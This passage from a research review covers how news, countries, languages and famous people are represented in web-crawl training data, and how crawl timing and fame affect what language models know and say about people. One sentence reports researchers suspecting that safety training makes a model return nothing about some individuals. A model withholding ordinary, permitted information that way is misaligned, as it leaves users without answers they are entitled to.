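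In C4, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times and Al Jazeera were among the 25 sites with the most text, although Google Patents was the largest. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* lists some of the most frequent domains in the unfiltered crawl as of December 2025, including blogspot.com, wikipedia.org and ebay.com but no newspapers. The list is incomplete, however, and a site with many short pages can rank high in a crawl without contributing much text.

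Filtering probably accounts for part of the contrast. C4's filters cut 1.4 trillion tokens of English to 156 billion. They dropped lines that did not end in punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. These rules remove many product listings and menus but few news articles, so they should raise the share of news.

The list of forbidden words can instead keep some stories out. It removed about 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the remaining text. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. The list included "sex", so it could remove a long report on a sex-discrimination case. When Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and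 politics.

A classifier that selects educational text, like FineWeb-Edu's, might rate an encyclopedia entry about a prime minister above a same-day news report of the prime minister's resignation. None of the audits measured whether this happens.

Developers also decide how much weight to give each source. Filtered Common Crawl text made up more than 80% of the text OpenAI assembled for GPT-3, the figure Baack gives, but 60% of the training mixture, the figure Dodge and colleagues give, because OpenAI sampled it less often than the smaller sources. Pages that Reddit users had linked to made up another 22% of the mixture. Developers can also add a news feed directly. The training data for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, included both a broad crawl and recent articles from Common Crawl's news feed.

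Whether this is too much news depends on what the model will be used for. Longpre and colleagues compared C4's largest domains with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the text in those domains, while fewer than 1% of the conversations appeared to be about news or current affairs. News was therefore heavily over-represented relative to what these users asked about. But the users had reached ChatGPT through a site for programmers and may not be typical, and a news article can also help a model answer a question about history or geography.

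### Which countries and languages?

In C4, 51.3% of pages were hosted in the United States. For every 1,000 pages hosted there, 34 were hosted in India, one in the Philippines and 0.3 in Nigeria, though all three countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is a poor guide to who wrote a page, since a newspaper in Lagos can rent a server in Virginia. The imbalance in authorship is probably smaller, but Dodge and colleagues' data are not enough to estimate by how much.

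*Infini-News* has a better measure for Common Crawl's news feed because it assigns articles to the outlet's home country. US outlets published 22.2% of the 1.36 billion articles, followed by outlets from Germany with 5.5% and from Italy, France, India and the United Kingdom with about 4% each. Another 16.6% have no assigned country. The feed contains about two articles per inhabitant of Greece and one for every 28 inhabitants of India.

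The imbalance between languages is larger still. English accounts for 37% of the articles. Greek has 18.5 million, while Yoruba, which has several times as many speakers, has about 42,000. Part of the reason is that the crawler finds news through feeds and sitemaps, so it tends to miss outlets that don't maintain them. Another collection could have a different balance. El Ouadi and Beskow's *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (2026) found that Common Crawl's feed and GDELT, another global news database, draw on considerably different sources.

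In some languages, a few state-funded newsrooms supply a large part of everything on the web. Li and colleagues matched the pages in FineWeb-2 against a list of state media websites:

| Language | State media share of all pages | Of those, from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
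| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The share is only 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese. Both languages have many state media pages, but they have far more text from other sources. In Belarusian, a politician whom the state outlets ignore has fewer other places to appear.

English web text also contains a lot of foreign state media. The English part of FineWeb has 8.3 million pages from Russian state outlets, more than the 6.4 million from British ones. These counts cover many crawls, so they include repeated copies of the same pages.

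The outlet can also affect how people are described. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Of these words, 73.2% were positive in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" and 65.7% in those mentioning "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. Removing one of these outlets from the crawl would probably change slightly how positively the remaining text describes each group.

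### Publishers that block crawlers

Many news outlets have blocked AI crawlers. Longpre and colleagues used old copies of robots.txt files to track which sites blocked crawlers each month. In April 2023, about 3% of the news text in the largest domains came from sites that fully blocked at least one of several AI-related organizations. A year later, the share was nearly 45%. Across all kinds of sites in the full corpora, it rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7%.

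These figures count a site as restricted even if it blocks only one organization. Sites blocked OpenAI the most at that time. In C4's largest domains, sites with 25.9% of the text blocked OpenAI, while sites with 13.3% blocked Common Crawl.

Other surveys counted sites instead of text. The Reuters Institute survey covered the 15 most widely used news sources in each of ten countries. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reported on top UK and US sites, using data from BuzzStream, a public-relations software company. BuzzStream's own article, *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, gives figures for each crawler. The widest sample, about 500 publishers, is in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. That sample is part of IPTC's monthly survey, *Metawatch* (2026), which covers 122 countries.

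| Date | Sites | Share that block |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Popular news sites in ten countries (Reuters Institute) | 48% block OpenAI |
| February 2024 | 106 of the biggest UK and US news sites (Tobitt) | 58% block at least one AI crawler |
| January 2026 | Almost 100 top UK and US news sites (Tobitt, BuzzStream) | 79% block at least one training crawler; 75% block Common Crawl |
| Autumn 2026 | About 500 publishers worldwide (IPTC) | 49% block at least one AI crawler; 41% block Common Crawl |

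The last two rows differ mainly because their samples include different outlets. Blocking has been most common among large outlets in rich countries. At the end of 2023, 79% of the popular sites in the United States blocked OpenAI, compared with 20% in Mexico and Poland. Print titles blocked it more often (57%) than outlets that began online (31%).

The news available for training depends partly on which publishers block AI crawlers. In January 2026, the BBC, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Associated Press blocked every AI crawler in BuzzStream's analysis, while Fox News, GB News, the Independent and Politico allowed them all. A corpus collected under these rules would contain the second group's coverage of 2026 but only secondhand versions of the first group's.

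Blocking a crawler prevents new copies but doesn't remove old ones. In its *Letter to Common Crawl 4.29.2026* (2026), the News Media Alliance, a trade group, asked Common Crawl to add hundreds of domains, including those of CNN, NBC News and many small local papers, to its list of sites that have opted out. The group also wrote that some members had asked Common Crawl more than two and a half years earlier to delete their past articles, without success. Common Crawl maintains that it complies with removal requests sent in good faith. Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that US digital publishers made similar demands in June.

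As long as the old copies stay in the archive, blocking crawlers adds to the temporal skew. If a town's only newspaper opted out in 2024, the archive would have years of articles about the mayor at the time and hardly any about the next one. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that such restrictions would bias training data toward older content. If Common Crawl deleted the old articles, the archive would have little about either mayor.

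Some evidence suggests that web crawls are already collecting less recent news. The monthly volume of Common Crawl's news feed peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022 and dropped from 2023. *Infini-News* mentions blocking of crawlers as a possible cause.

Li and colleagues found a sharper change in English state media. Controlled outlets' share of these pages was 39% in 2013, and it rose from about 60% in late 2024 to 93% in mid-2025. The recent rise came almost entirely from a several-fold drop in pages from independent outlets. Combined, the study's percentages imply that independent outlets fell from about 0.22% of all English pages in 2013 to about 0.01% in 2025, while controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%.

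The researchers inferred from page counts that the 2024 drop came from publishers opting out. The size of the shift depends on how they classified outlets. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and the US agency that runs Voice of America had just moved from "independent" to "controlled" that year. With 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%. State media make up less than 1% of the pages, so the result may not hold for commercial newspapers.

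It is harder to tell how blocking affects the largest commercial models. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and Tobitt quotes an industry technologist who found many of the files misconfigured. Some publishers also license articles directly to developers, as Axel Springer did with OpenAI. Among the top UK and US sites, 62% blocked OpenAI's training crawler but only 46% opted out of Google's AI training, so two developers that both respect these restrictions could end up with quite different records of the same month.

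The trend could also reverse. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* found that large publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost website traffic compared with those that did not.

### Nobody has counted the people

No published audit appears to count the named people in any of these corpora by year. Existing audits count addresses, hosts, topics, outlets and languages. They show that news is a substantial part of the text and that the mix changes over time, but not how many people from the news of 2013 are in C4, or whether the politicians of 2020 dominate the 2020 portion of FineWeb-Edu. Researchers have counted how often particular people and facts appear in training text, mostly to explain what models know, but they did not break those counts down by year.

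Such a count would be fairly easy for the news feed, because *Infini-News* has a separate index for each year and can find every occurrence of an exact string in well under a second. A researcher would still have to distinguish between the two presidents named George Bush and add up the counts for spellings in different alphabets. The index also keeps duplicates, so the researcher would have to decide whether a wire story that 200 newspapers printed should count once or 200 times.

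For a broad crawl, the researcher would also need to know when each page was written. Publication dates in the page code or web address would help with news articles, but forum posts, company pages and undated biographies would need another method. Counting by crawl year would be much simpler, but it would mix changes in fame with changes in the crawler.

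## How does fame at the time of collection shape what a model knows and says about a person?

Several research teams have counted how often a person or fact appears in an entire training corpus and compared the count with a model's answers. The counts predict the answers fairly well, but they usually pool all years, so they don't distinguish people who were in the news when crawlers collected the text from people who have been famous for a century.

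### More documents, better answers

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents relevant to trivia questions. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find these documents, they used software to tag the people, places and other named things in 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora, including C4, the Pile and Wikipedia. The count is rough, since in a hand check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

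Even so, accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its training text, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

Rarely mentioned facts might be harder to learn for reasons other than their rarity. To check, the researchers trained two smaller models, one on all of C4 and the other on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions, a cut of about 30%. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the cut. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so the cut made little difference there. This suggests that the relevant documents cause the higher accuracy.

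Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views to measure the popularity of the subjects in their question set, PopQA, which range from very popular to obscure. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, got 16% right, and a version of GPT-3 probably about 30 times as large got 19%. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy also declines from popular to obscure subjects. Even for the most popular group, GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions correctly.

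Models have improved a lot since then, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists rare and time-dependent facts among their persistent failures. Looking up documents when a question arrives helps more with rare facts than using a larger model does.

The evidence so far concerns fame in general, not fame at the time of collection. Kandpal's team found that the five corpora agreed closely on which trivia facts were common, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) They concluded that adding more varied sources would help little. But the Wikipedia copy and C4 date from only four months apart, December 2018 and April 2019, and trivia questions tend to be about settled facts. Corpora from 2005 and 2025 might agree much less about politicians.

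### Counting every mention

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of the OLMo models' training text, which they could do because it is public. From Wikidata, a public database of facts, they drew 5,000 entities at random for each of five types: people, locations, organizations, works of art and products. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, then counted how many times each entity's remaining names appear in the text. They call this count the entity's pretraining exposure.

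For each type, the researchers kept the 200 entities with the lowest exposure, which they called sparse, and the 200 with the highest, which they called popular. They then asked two OLMo models how popular each one was. In one version, the model gave a score from 0 to 1,000. In the other, it chose the more popular of two entities, over and over, and a statistical model turned the choices into a ranking. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with exposure, for people and the larger of the two models:

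| Measure | All 400 people | 200 sparse | 200 popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, 2015–2024 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Model's score from 0 to 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Model's choices between pairs | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

The correlations in the first column are inflated because the sample leaves out everybody between the popular and sparse groups. A measure that ranked every popular person above every sparse one, but ordered the people within each group at random, would still have a correlation of 0.75 with exposure. The first column therefore mostly shows that the model can tell very prominent people from very obscure ones. Exposure predicts the model's pairwise choices moderately well among the popular people but very poorly among the sparse ones.

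Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments align more closely with exposure than with Wikipedia popularity. Their published correlations don't test this directly, because they compare exposure with the judgments and with page views, but not the judgments with page views. For people, exposure predicts the larger model's pairwise choices about as well as it predicts page views. Averaged over all five types, it predicts the model's choices somewhat better (0.80 against 0.76).

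Mentions count equally regardless of their dates. A minister with a million mentions in 2016 and a novelist with 100,000 a year for a decade have the same exposure. However, the researchers stopped counting page views at the end of 2024, the corpus's cutoff, because subjects such as Greenland can become much more popular afterward.

France appears about three times as often as Brazil in OLMo 2's pretraining text, although Brazil has about 15 times the area. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch and repeatedly asked them during training which of two countries was larger. Early on, the models tended to pick the country that had been mentioned more often so far. When the researchers resampled the text so that countries appeared about equally often, this tendency weakened and the models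 learned the correct answers sooner. Resampling also changed what the text was about, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have contributed to the result.

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 showed the same early tendency to choose the more famous item. At its first public checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, the number of mentions explained its choices better than the correct answer did in 15 of 18 kinds of comparison. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller, older or otherwise lower-ranking item, where the more famous choice is usually wrong. The tendency mostly faded with training, but it never quite disappeared in the small models, which remained more accurate when the right answer was the more famous one.

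### Are obscure people just too recent?

If a model produces no information about a person, the simplest explanation is that the person became known after the model's training data ended. A newer model would then fix the problem. Li and Shi (2026) tested this explanation in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, using a score they call NameRank.

NameRank is the share of 36 models that recognize the name of a person or thing, so a score of 0.5 means that 18 models do. Each model received the name with a short description, such as "a professor of mathematics at MIT", and was asked what it knew. A separate model judged the answers and counted one as recognition only if it contained a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the description. Invented people scored at most 0.02.

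The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton scored 1.00, and physicists with a Nobel Prize averaged 0.98. Ordinary researchers averaged 0.40, and gold medalists from the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12. Companies and tools often scored higher than the people who made them. The AI search company Perplexity scored 0.89, its chief executive Aravind Srinivas 0.75, and another co-founder, Johnny Ho, 0.28.

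Models with later training cutoffs (when their training data end) recognized more people, including many who had been well known for years. A reference group that includes Hinton gained about 0.23 for each year the cutoff moved later, and computer science professors gained 0.30. Li and Shi attribute this to newer models being more capable and more willing to commit to an answer. The choice of models may also explain some of the gain. The three with the earliest cutoffs are Mistral and Llama models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, while the later ones include GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

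A general rise like this makes it hard to see what crossing a cutoff does for a newcomer. Li and Shi therefore used a difference-in-differences test, which compares the change in one group with the change in a control group over the same period. They chose the people on the author lists of two documents with known dates. One was the December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model. The other was the GPT-5 system card, the safety and capabilities document that OpenAI published in August 2025. The controls were groups who had been on the web long before, such as established researchers.

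| Average NameRank | DeepSeek-V3 authors | GPT-5 system-card authors |
|---|---|---|
| Models with cutoffs before the document | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Models with cutoffs after the document | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Change | +0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change in controls | +0.35 | +0.16 |
| Difference between the two changes | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The authors gained less than the controls once their names could be in the training data, which suggests that timing was not the main reason for their obscurity. Li and Shi conclude that being in the training text is necessary for recognition but far from sufficient.

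The negative signs probably exaggerate how far the two author groups fall behind. Established researchers start near the middle of the scale, where a better model can easily recognize many more of them, while the author groups start near zero. Olympiad gold medalists, who are about as obscure as the authors, gained only 0.07 a year. Compared with them, the author groups would fall behind by 0.03 and 0.05 a year. The levels are also inexact. Li and Shi elsewhere give the system-card authors an average of 0.09, which can't be an average of 0.05 and 0.04.

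Models whose training data ended after the documents came out still failed to recognize the DeepSeek authors 88% of the time and the OpenAI authors 96% of the time, so a later crawl hardly helps models recognize people like these. This simpler result doesn't depend on the controls.

But these names come from long lists of contributors, most of whom got little or no coverage of their own. A new prime minister gets thousands of pages within weeks, and the test doesn't measure how quickly models learn about someone like that. It is quite possible that most of the people a model doesn't know will always be obscure, and that a few are important people who became prominent too recently for its training data to cover them.

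A model can also decline to answer about people it has read about. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models for everything they knew about randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects and checked the answers against Wikipedia and other web pages. All three models compared did worst on people out of ten kinds of subject. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.23 for people and 0.54 for events. It returned nothing for 32 of the 100 people, and the researchers suspect that safety training has made it withhold information about individuals. That may explain the empty answers, but perhaps not the whole gap between people and other subjects, since the other two models, from different companies, also did worst on people. A random person with a Wikipedia article may just be more obscure than a random event with one.

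### The date of the news

Because the people in their main groups are known for their careers rather than for a moment that can be dated, Li and Shi also tested the models on 258 news events from 2021 to 2023. They measured public attention by daily Wikipedia page views. Recognition rose from 0.61 for the 10% of events that got the least attention to 0.95 for the 10% that got the most.

They then split each event's total page views over a year into two factors, the number of views on the busiest day and an effective duration (the total divided by that number). The peak mattered about three times as much as the duration. Li and Shi's explanation is that journalists write most of the documents that name an event during its peak, while later readers add little new text. Page views can't confirm this, because they count readers, not documents. If they are right, this favors people like person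 A in the invented example at the start, who had one year of intense coverage. But the test covers only one year per event, so it can't show how such a person would compare with someone who had steady coverage for twenty years.

When events had received equal attention, models still recognized those from 2023 less often than those from 2021, by 0.13. For 2022 the gap was only 0.03. Li and Shi give two possible reasons. The more important is probably that people were still writing about the 2023 events when the crawls took place, a lag one would expect from a broad crawl. The other is that some models' training data ended during 2023, but only three of the 36 had cutoffs that early, all between October and December. Even if those three had missed every event of the year, the average would have fallen by only 0.08. Li and Shi predict that the gap will shrink when they repeat the test with newer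 models.

They also argue, with weaker evidence, that NameRank measures the total text published about a person over time, not current attention. Nobel, Turing and Fields laureates score equally well however long ago they won, but nearly all of them are at the top of the scale, where a small decline wouldn't show. Olympiad medalists' scores don't depend on the year they won either, but few of their medals ever got much news coverage, so there was little attention to lose.

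Models also have trouble dating the facts they have learned. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested 18 models on 2,003 past facts, using many pairs of dates for each. For example, they checked whether a model gave the answer "Barack Obama" a higher probability after a question about the US president in 2011 than after the same question about 1998. The five best models chose the right date in 72% to 83% of comparisons, but the most reliable model got every comparison right for only 6% of the facts.

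The models gave fairly high probabilities to the years in which a fact began or ended. The researchers suggest that training text mentions those years more often, since elections and resignations make news. This is plausible, but a more ordinary explanation is that those years can be largely correct answers. Obama, for example, was president for most of 2009.

### Facts that vary from crawl to crawl

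Another way to bring in time is to compare models that differ only in the year of their training data. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, used eight such point-in-time models, each of which had trained on a single crawl year from 2017 to 2024. They took 16,239 multiple-choice questions from six standard tests and measured how well each yearly model predicted the question together with its correct answer. The measure was the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The temporal variability score is then

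score = standard deviation of the loss across the eight years / mean loss

A question with a mean loss of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a score of 0.05. A high score means that the loss depends a good deal on which year's crawl a model trained on. Su and colleagues take a high score as a sign that the underlying knowledge is more common in some years' text than in others, although the score measures the models' predictions, not the text.

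The researchers sorted the questions into low, medium and high groups of similar length and tested six ordinary models at many points during pretraining. At the start, the models did about equally well on the low and high groups. By the end, they were more accurate on the high group in 34 of 36 combinations of model and test. The average lead was 7.3 points, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

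Models do better on knowledge that comes and goes partly because the high group is slightly easier. Dividing by the mean loss gives a higher score to questions that models already predict well. After adjusting for this, the lead fell to 3.7 points. After further adjustments for how well the yearly models answered the questions, it fell to 1.4 points and held in only 22 of 36 combinations. The lead held up best under the first adjustment on tests of science and school subjects, where it was 6.9 points and appeared in all 18 combinations.

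The rest may come from facts whose loss stays steady because no crawl contains enough text to teach them, so none of the yearly models learns them. When a fact's loss varies between the yearly models, at least some years' text must be affecting it, so models can probably learn the fact from text. An ordinary model trains on many years at once and benefits from the years whose text helps teach the fact. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that the high group pulled ahead late in training.

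The result is not evidence that news coverage helps, since the high group includes questions with no obvious link to the news, such as when a meteoroid becomes a meteorite and how to tell that baked goods are done. Three of the tests also had similar ups and downs across the years, which suggests that changes to the whole crawl, such as its 2017 expansion, affected many questions at once. The method would reveal more with questions about people, because a senator's name should fit some years much better than others.

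### What follows "Donald"

Heavy coverage of one person can also affect how a model treats everyone with the same first name. *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) studied this in four experiments on models from 2018 and 2019.

The first experiment tested surnames. The researchers took the people most discussed in US news in 2018, along with a list of important historical figures. They gave each model a text ending in a first name and checked whether its most likely continuation was the famous person's surname. With the first name alone, GPT-2 XL, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT-2 family, completed 50.7% of the news names this way and 28.1% of the historical ones. The texts also came in versions that imitated a CNN report, a new biography and an informal introduction. These are GPT-2 XL's most likely continuations for some of the names:

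| First name | Name alone | After a CNN report | After a new biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump, 71% | Trump, 99% | Trump, 93% |
| Hillary | Clinton, 81% | Clinton, 92% | Clinton, 83% |
| Robert | B. Reich, 2% | Mueller, 82% | F. Kennedy, 14% |
| Marco | Rubio, 15% | Rubio, 98% | Polo, 68% |
| Benjamin | Netanyahu, 11% | Netanyahu, 79% | Franklin, 61% |

"Trump" is a reasonable name to expect in a CNN report, but the model still gave it a probability of 34% after "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", where there is less reason to expect it.

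The kind of training text made a large difference. GPT-2 XL, which trained on web pages that included news, completed 45% of the news names on average over the four kinds of text, compared with 5% for the original GPT, which trained on fiction. Transformer-XL, which trained on Wikipedia, completed 15% of the news names and 42% of the historical ones.

Some of these completions clearly reflect the news of a particular period. Robert was the third most common first name in the 1990 US census, so a web corpus contains many Roberts. GPT-2 XL nevertheless predicted that a Robert in a CNN report would be Robert Mueller, who was then leading the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. "Hillary" is weaker evidence, because Clinton had been in the news for more than 25 years and few other well-known people share the name. The list of news names also came from a single year, so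 the experiment couldn't detect surnames from earlier news, such as that of 2005.

In the second experiment, each model wrote 50 continuations of "[name] is a" for every name on a long list of common and newsworthy names. Shwartz and colleagues removed the names from the continuations and trained simple classifiers to tell which of two names of the same gender a text was about. This would be difficult if a model wrote about people named Donald the same way it wrote about people named Gary. The average F1 score for GPT-2 XL's texts was 0.55 overall, but 0.97 for Bernie, 0.92 for Donald and 0.87 for Hillary.

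Irma was also easy to identify, with a score of 0.74. The researchers attributed this to Hurricane Irma, which struck the Caribbean and Florida in September 2017. This is perhaps the clearest dated association in the study, because a web corpus from 2015 could have contained many women called Irma but no mention of that hurricane.

The third experiment used software to rate how negative the same continuations were, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-2 XL, the average rating was 0.33, and most names were close to it. Donald scored 0.55, Barack 0.51 and Hillary 0.49, which fits a model trained on a lot of political argument. But the most negative name was Alice, at 0.62, and no Alice was on the list of people in the news. Fame therefore can't be the only source of such differences, and with 50 texts per name, some of them may be due to chance.

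### When swapping two names changes the answer

In the fourth experiment, Shwartz and colleagues looked for consequences in a practical task, reading comprehension. They wrote 26 short templates about two people and filled them with pairs of names. If a passage describes what each person did, swapping the names throughout should only swap them in the answer. The researchers counted how often the swap instead changed which of the two roles a model chose.

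In RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that the researchers fine-tuned on a standard set of reading-comprehension questions, this happened in 9.8% of cases overall and 34.6% of those involving the name Hillary. In the smaller RoBERTa-base, it happened in 15.7% of cases overall and 36.8% of those involving Meghan, the most affected name. Meghan Markle had married into the British royal family in 2018. Other names high on the lists, such as Emily and Thomas, have no such explanation.

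Extra training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When RoBERTa-large was first trained on RACE, a large collection of exam questions about short texts, the overall rate fell from 9.8% to 7.7% and the rate for Hillary fell by half, to 17.1%. But on the five worst templates, the rate rose slightly, from 31.2% to 33.8%. Models fine-tuned on Winogrande, a set of puzzles about which of two people or things a sentence refers to, had much lower rates. The rate for RoBERTa-large was 2.5%, or 0.2% when it was also trained on RACE. The researchers suspect that Winogrande helps because its many examples use names generically, which weakens the link between a first name and one famous person.

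Names can also affect summaries. In *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, Zhou and Tan (2023) used news articles from 2020 and 2021, including 157,648 that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced every mention of one president with the other and compared summaries of the original and altered articles. Since only the name changed, any other difference between the summaries had to come from the summarization model.

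All four models tested used the title "Vice President" more often when Biden's name replaced Trump's, even for articles from 2021, when Biden was president for all but the first 20 days. Substituting Barack Obama's or George W. Bush's name had no such consistent effect. Biden was vice president from 2009 to 2017, and three of the models were trained to summarize on news published between 2007 and 2015. The fourth selects sentences from the article instead of writing its own. Of all the results on associations, the Biden result comes closest to showing the effect of fame at a particular time, because he stayed famous throughout and only his office changed.

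The size of the effect is less clear. Zhou and Tan report the statistical significance of each difference, but with this many articles even a very small difference can be highly significant. They also found that the three models that write their own sentences mentioned Trump less often than the other presidents in otherwise identical articles. That difference is harder to tie to one period, since Trump had been both a celebrity and a president by then.

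Models also learn associations with names that don't come from a famous person. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) traced links between names and nationalities from pretraining into summaries, where they became false statements about the people in the article. Changing the fine-tuning data or method could reduce the number of false statements, but the same types of error remained. If this also holds for associations with famous people, fine-tuning might make the vice-president error rarer without removing the association, learned from old news, that causes it.

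### Names in newer models

The models in these name experiments came out between 2018 and 2020. They are far smaller than the chatbots of 2026, and most had none of the post-training that teaches a chatbot to ask which Donald the user means. Current models may therefore respond differently to a first name.

In Li and Shi's 2026 tests, each question included a description to prevent confusion between people with the same name. Even so, when the models answered instead of replying "unknown", about a third of the answers contained no verifiable fact about the right person or thing. Some were fluent biographies of somebody else, and the most extreme were entirely fabricated accounts of little-known researchers with common names. Li had earlier found that a common East Asian surname roughly halved a researcher's chance of being recognized. A famous namesake could make this worse, but the 2026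 tests didn't record whose biography a model had given by mistake.

Researchers could test this more directly with point-in-time models like the eight that Su and colleagues used. They could give each yearly model the CNN sentence ending in "Robert" and see when "Mueller" becomes the most likely surname, and how many years it takes to disappear.

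## How much worse do models do on text from after their training data?

A model's training data end at some date, but people may use the model for years afterward on text with new names and subjects. Researchers use the term "temporal misalignment" for the time gap between a model's training data and the data it is tested or used on. The effect on performance depends heavily on the model and the task. In one comparison of 21 programs, the worst lost a fifth of its score on news from 24 years later, while the best five lost nothing.

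Liu and Ritter (2022) made that comparison in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, using taggers, programs that mark the names in a text. Researchers have trained and compared taggers for about 20 years on CoNLL-2003, a set of Reuters articles with every person, organization, place and other name labeled. Almost all of its test articles date from 5 to 7 December 1996. Liu and Ritter built a new test set of about the same number of words, CoNLL++, from Reuters articles of 5 to 7 December 2020. They labeled the names themselves and mixed in some of the 1996 articles to check that they were following the original rules. Their labels on the 1996 articles agreed with the original ones at an F1 score of 95.5 out of 100.

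They then trained the taggers on the original CoNLL-2003 training articles and tested them on both sets. None of the taggers had pretraining text from December 2020 or later. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Tagger | Pretraining text ends (approximate) | 1996 news | 2020 news |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 2014 | 91.0 | 72.6 |
| Stanford NLP | no pretraining | 88.3 | 76.6 |
| ELMo | 2011 | 92.4 | 87.1 |
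| Flair | 2014 | 92.5 | 87.3 |
| BERT-large | 2018 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2019 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| LUKE | 2019 | 94.3 | 95.3 |

The test on 1996 articles is a poor guide to which tagger works best on modern news. Flair beats BERT-large on that test but scores 2.6 points lower than BERT-large on articles from 2020.

### Overfitting or age?

The drops could come from overfitting as well as temporal misalignment. For two decades, researchers kept the design changes that raised scores on the same test articles, so some taggers may fit the quirks of those articles. Those taggers would score lower on any new test.

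Liu and Ritter found little sign of overfitting to the 1996 test. Across the taggers, each extra point on that test was associated with about 2.7 extra points on the 2020 test, whereas a point gained by overfitting should have been associated with less than one. This isn't conclusive, because the better taggers also tended to have newer pretraining text, which would have raised their 2020 scores even if part of their lead on the 1996 test came from overfitting.

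They also reshuffled the original dataset into new training and test portions and retrained 17 of the taggers. An overfitted tagger should do worse on a new test from the same period, but 15 of the 17 did slightly better. They had the computing budget for only one reshuffle, which may have produced an easier test by chance.

To test the effect of the pretraining text's age directly, Liu and Ritter retrained ELMo and Flair, two methods from 2018 that had learned mainly from news of 2007 to 2011. After ELMo was retrained on news from 2016 to 2019, its score on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8, while its score on the 1996 articles barely changed. Flair improved less, gaining 1.15 points on the 2020 articles and losing 1.55 on the 1996 articles, so the gap between its two scores narrowed mostly because it got worse on the older articles.

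Retraining RoBERTa from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers took 13 copies of a smaller version and gave each one extra pretraining on news from a different year, from 2007 to 2019. Copies trained on later years tended to do better on the 2020 test relative to the 1996 test, with a correlation of 0.55. But all 13 scored between 92.7 and 93.3 on the 2020 test, and the correlation falls to about 0.3 without the 2019 copy.

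The ELMo experiment is good evidence that old pretraining text can lower scores on new articles. Liu and Ritter make the stronger claim that the age of this text is the main reason some taggers handle new articles better than others. That is harder to establish because the taggers pretrained on the newest text were mostly also the largest and most modern. The age of the labeled examples seems to matter much less here, since the best taggers were trained on the original CoNLL-2003 articles and still scored above 93 on news from 2020.

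### Which words and tasks suffer most?

In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of language models on equal amounts of text. One model's text ended in September 2017, while the control model's text included documents from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both models on the same set of other documents from those two years. Without the control, a rise in perplexity from one month to the next might only reflect longer articles in the later month.

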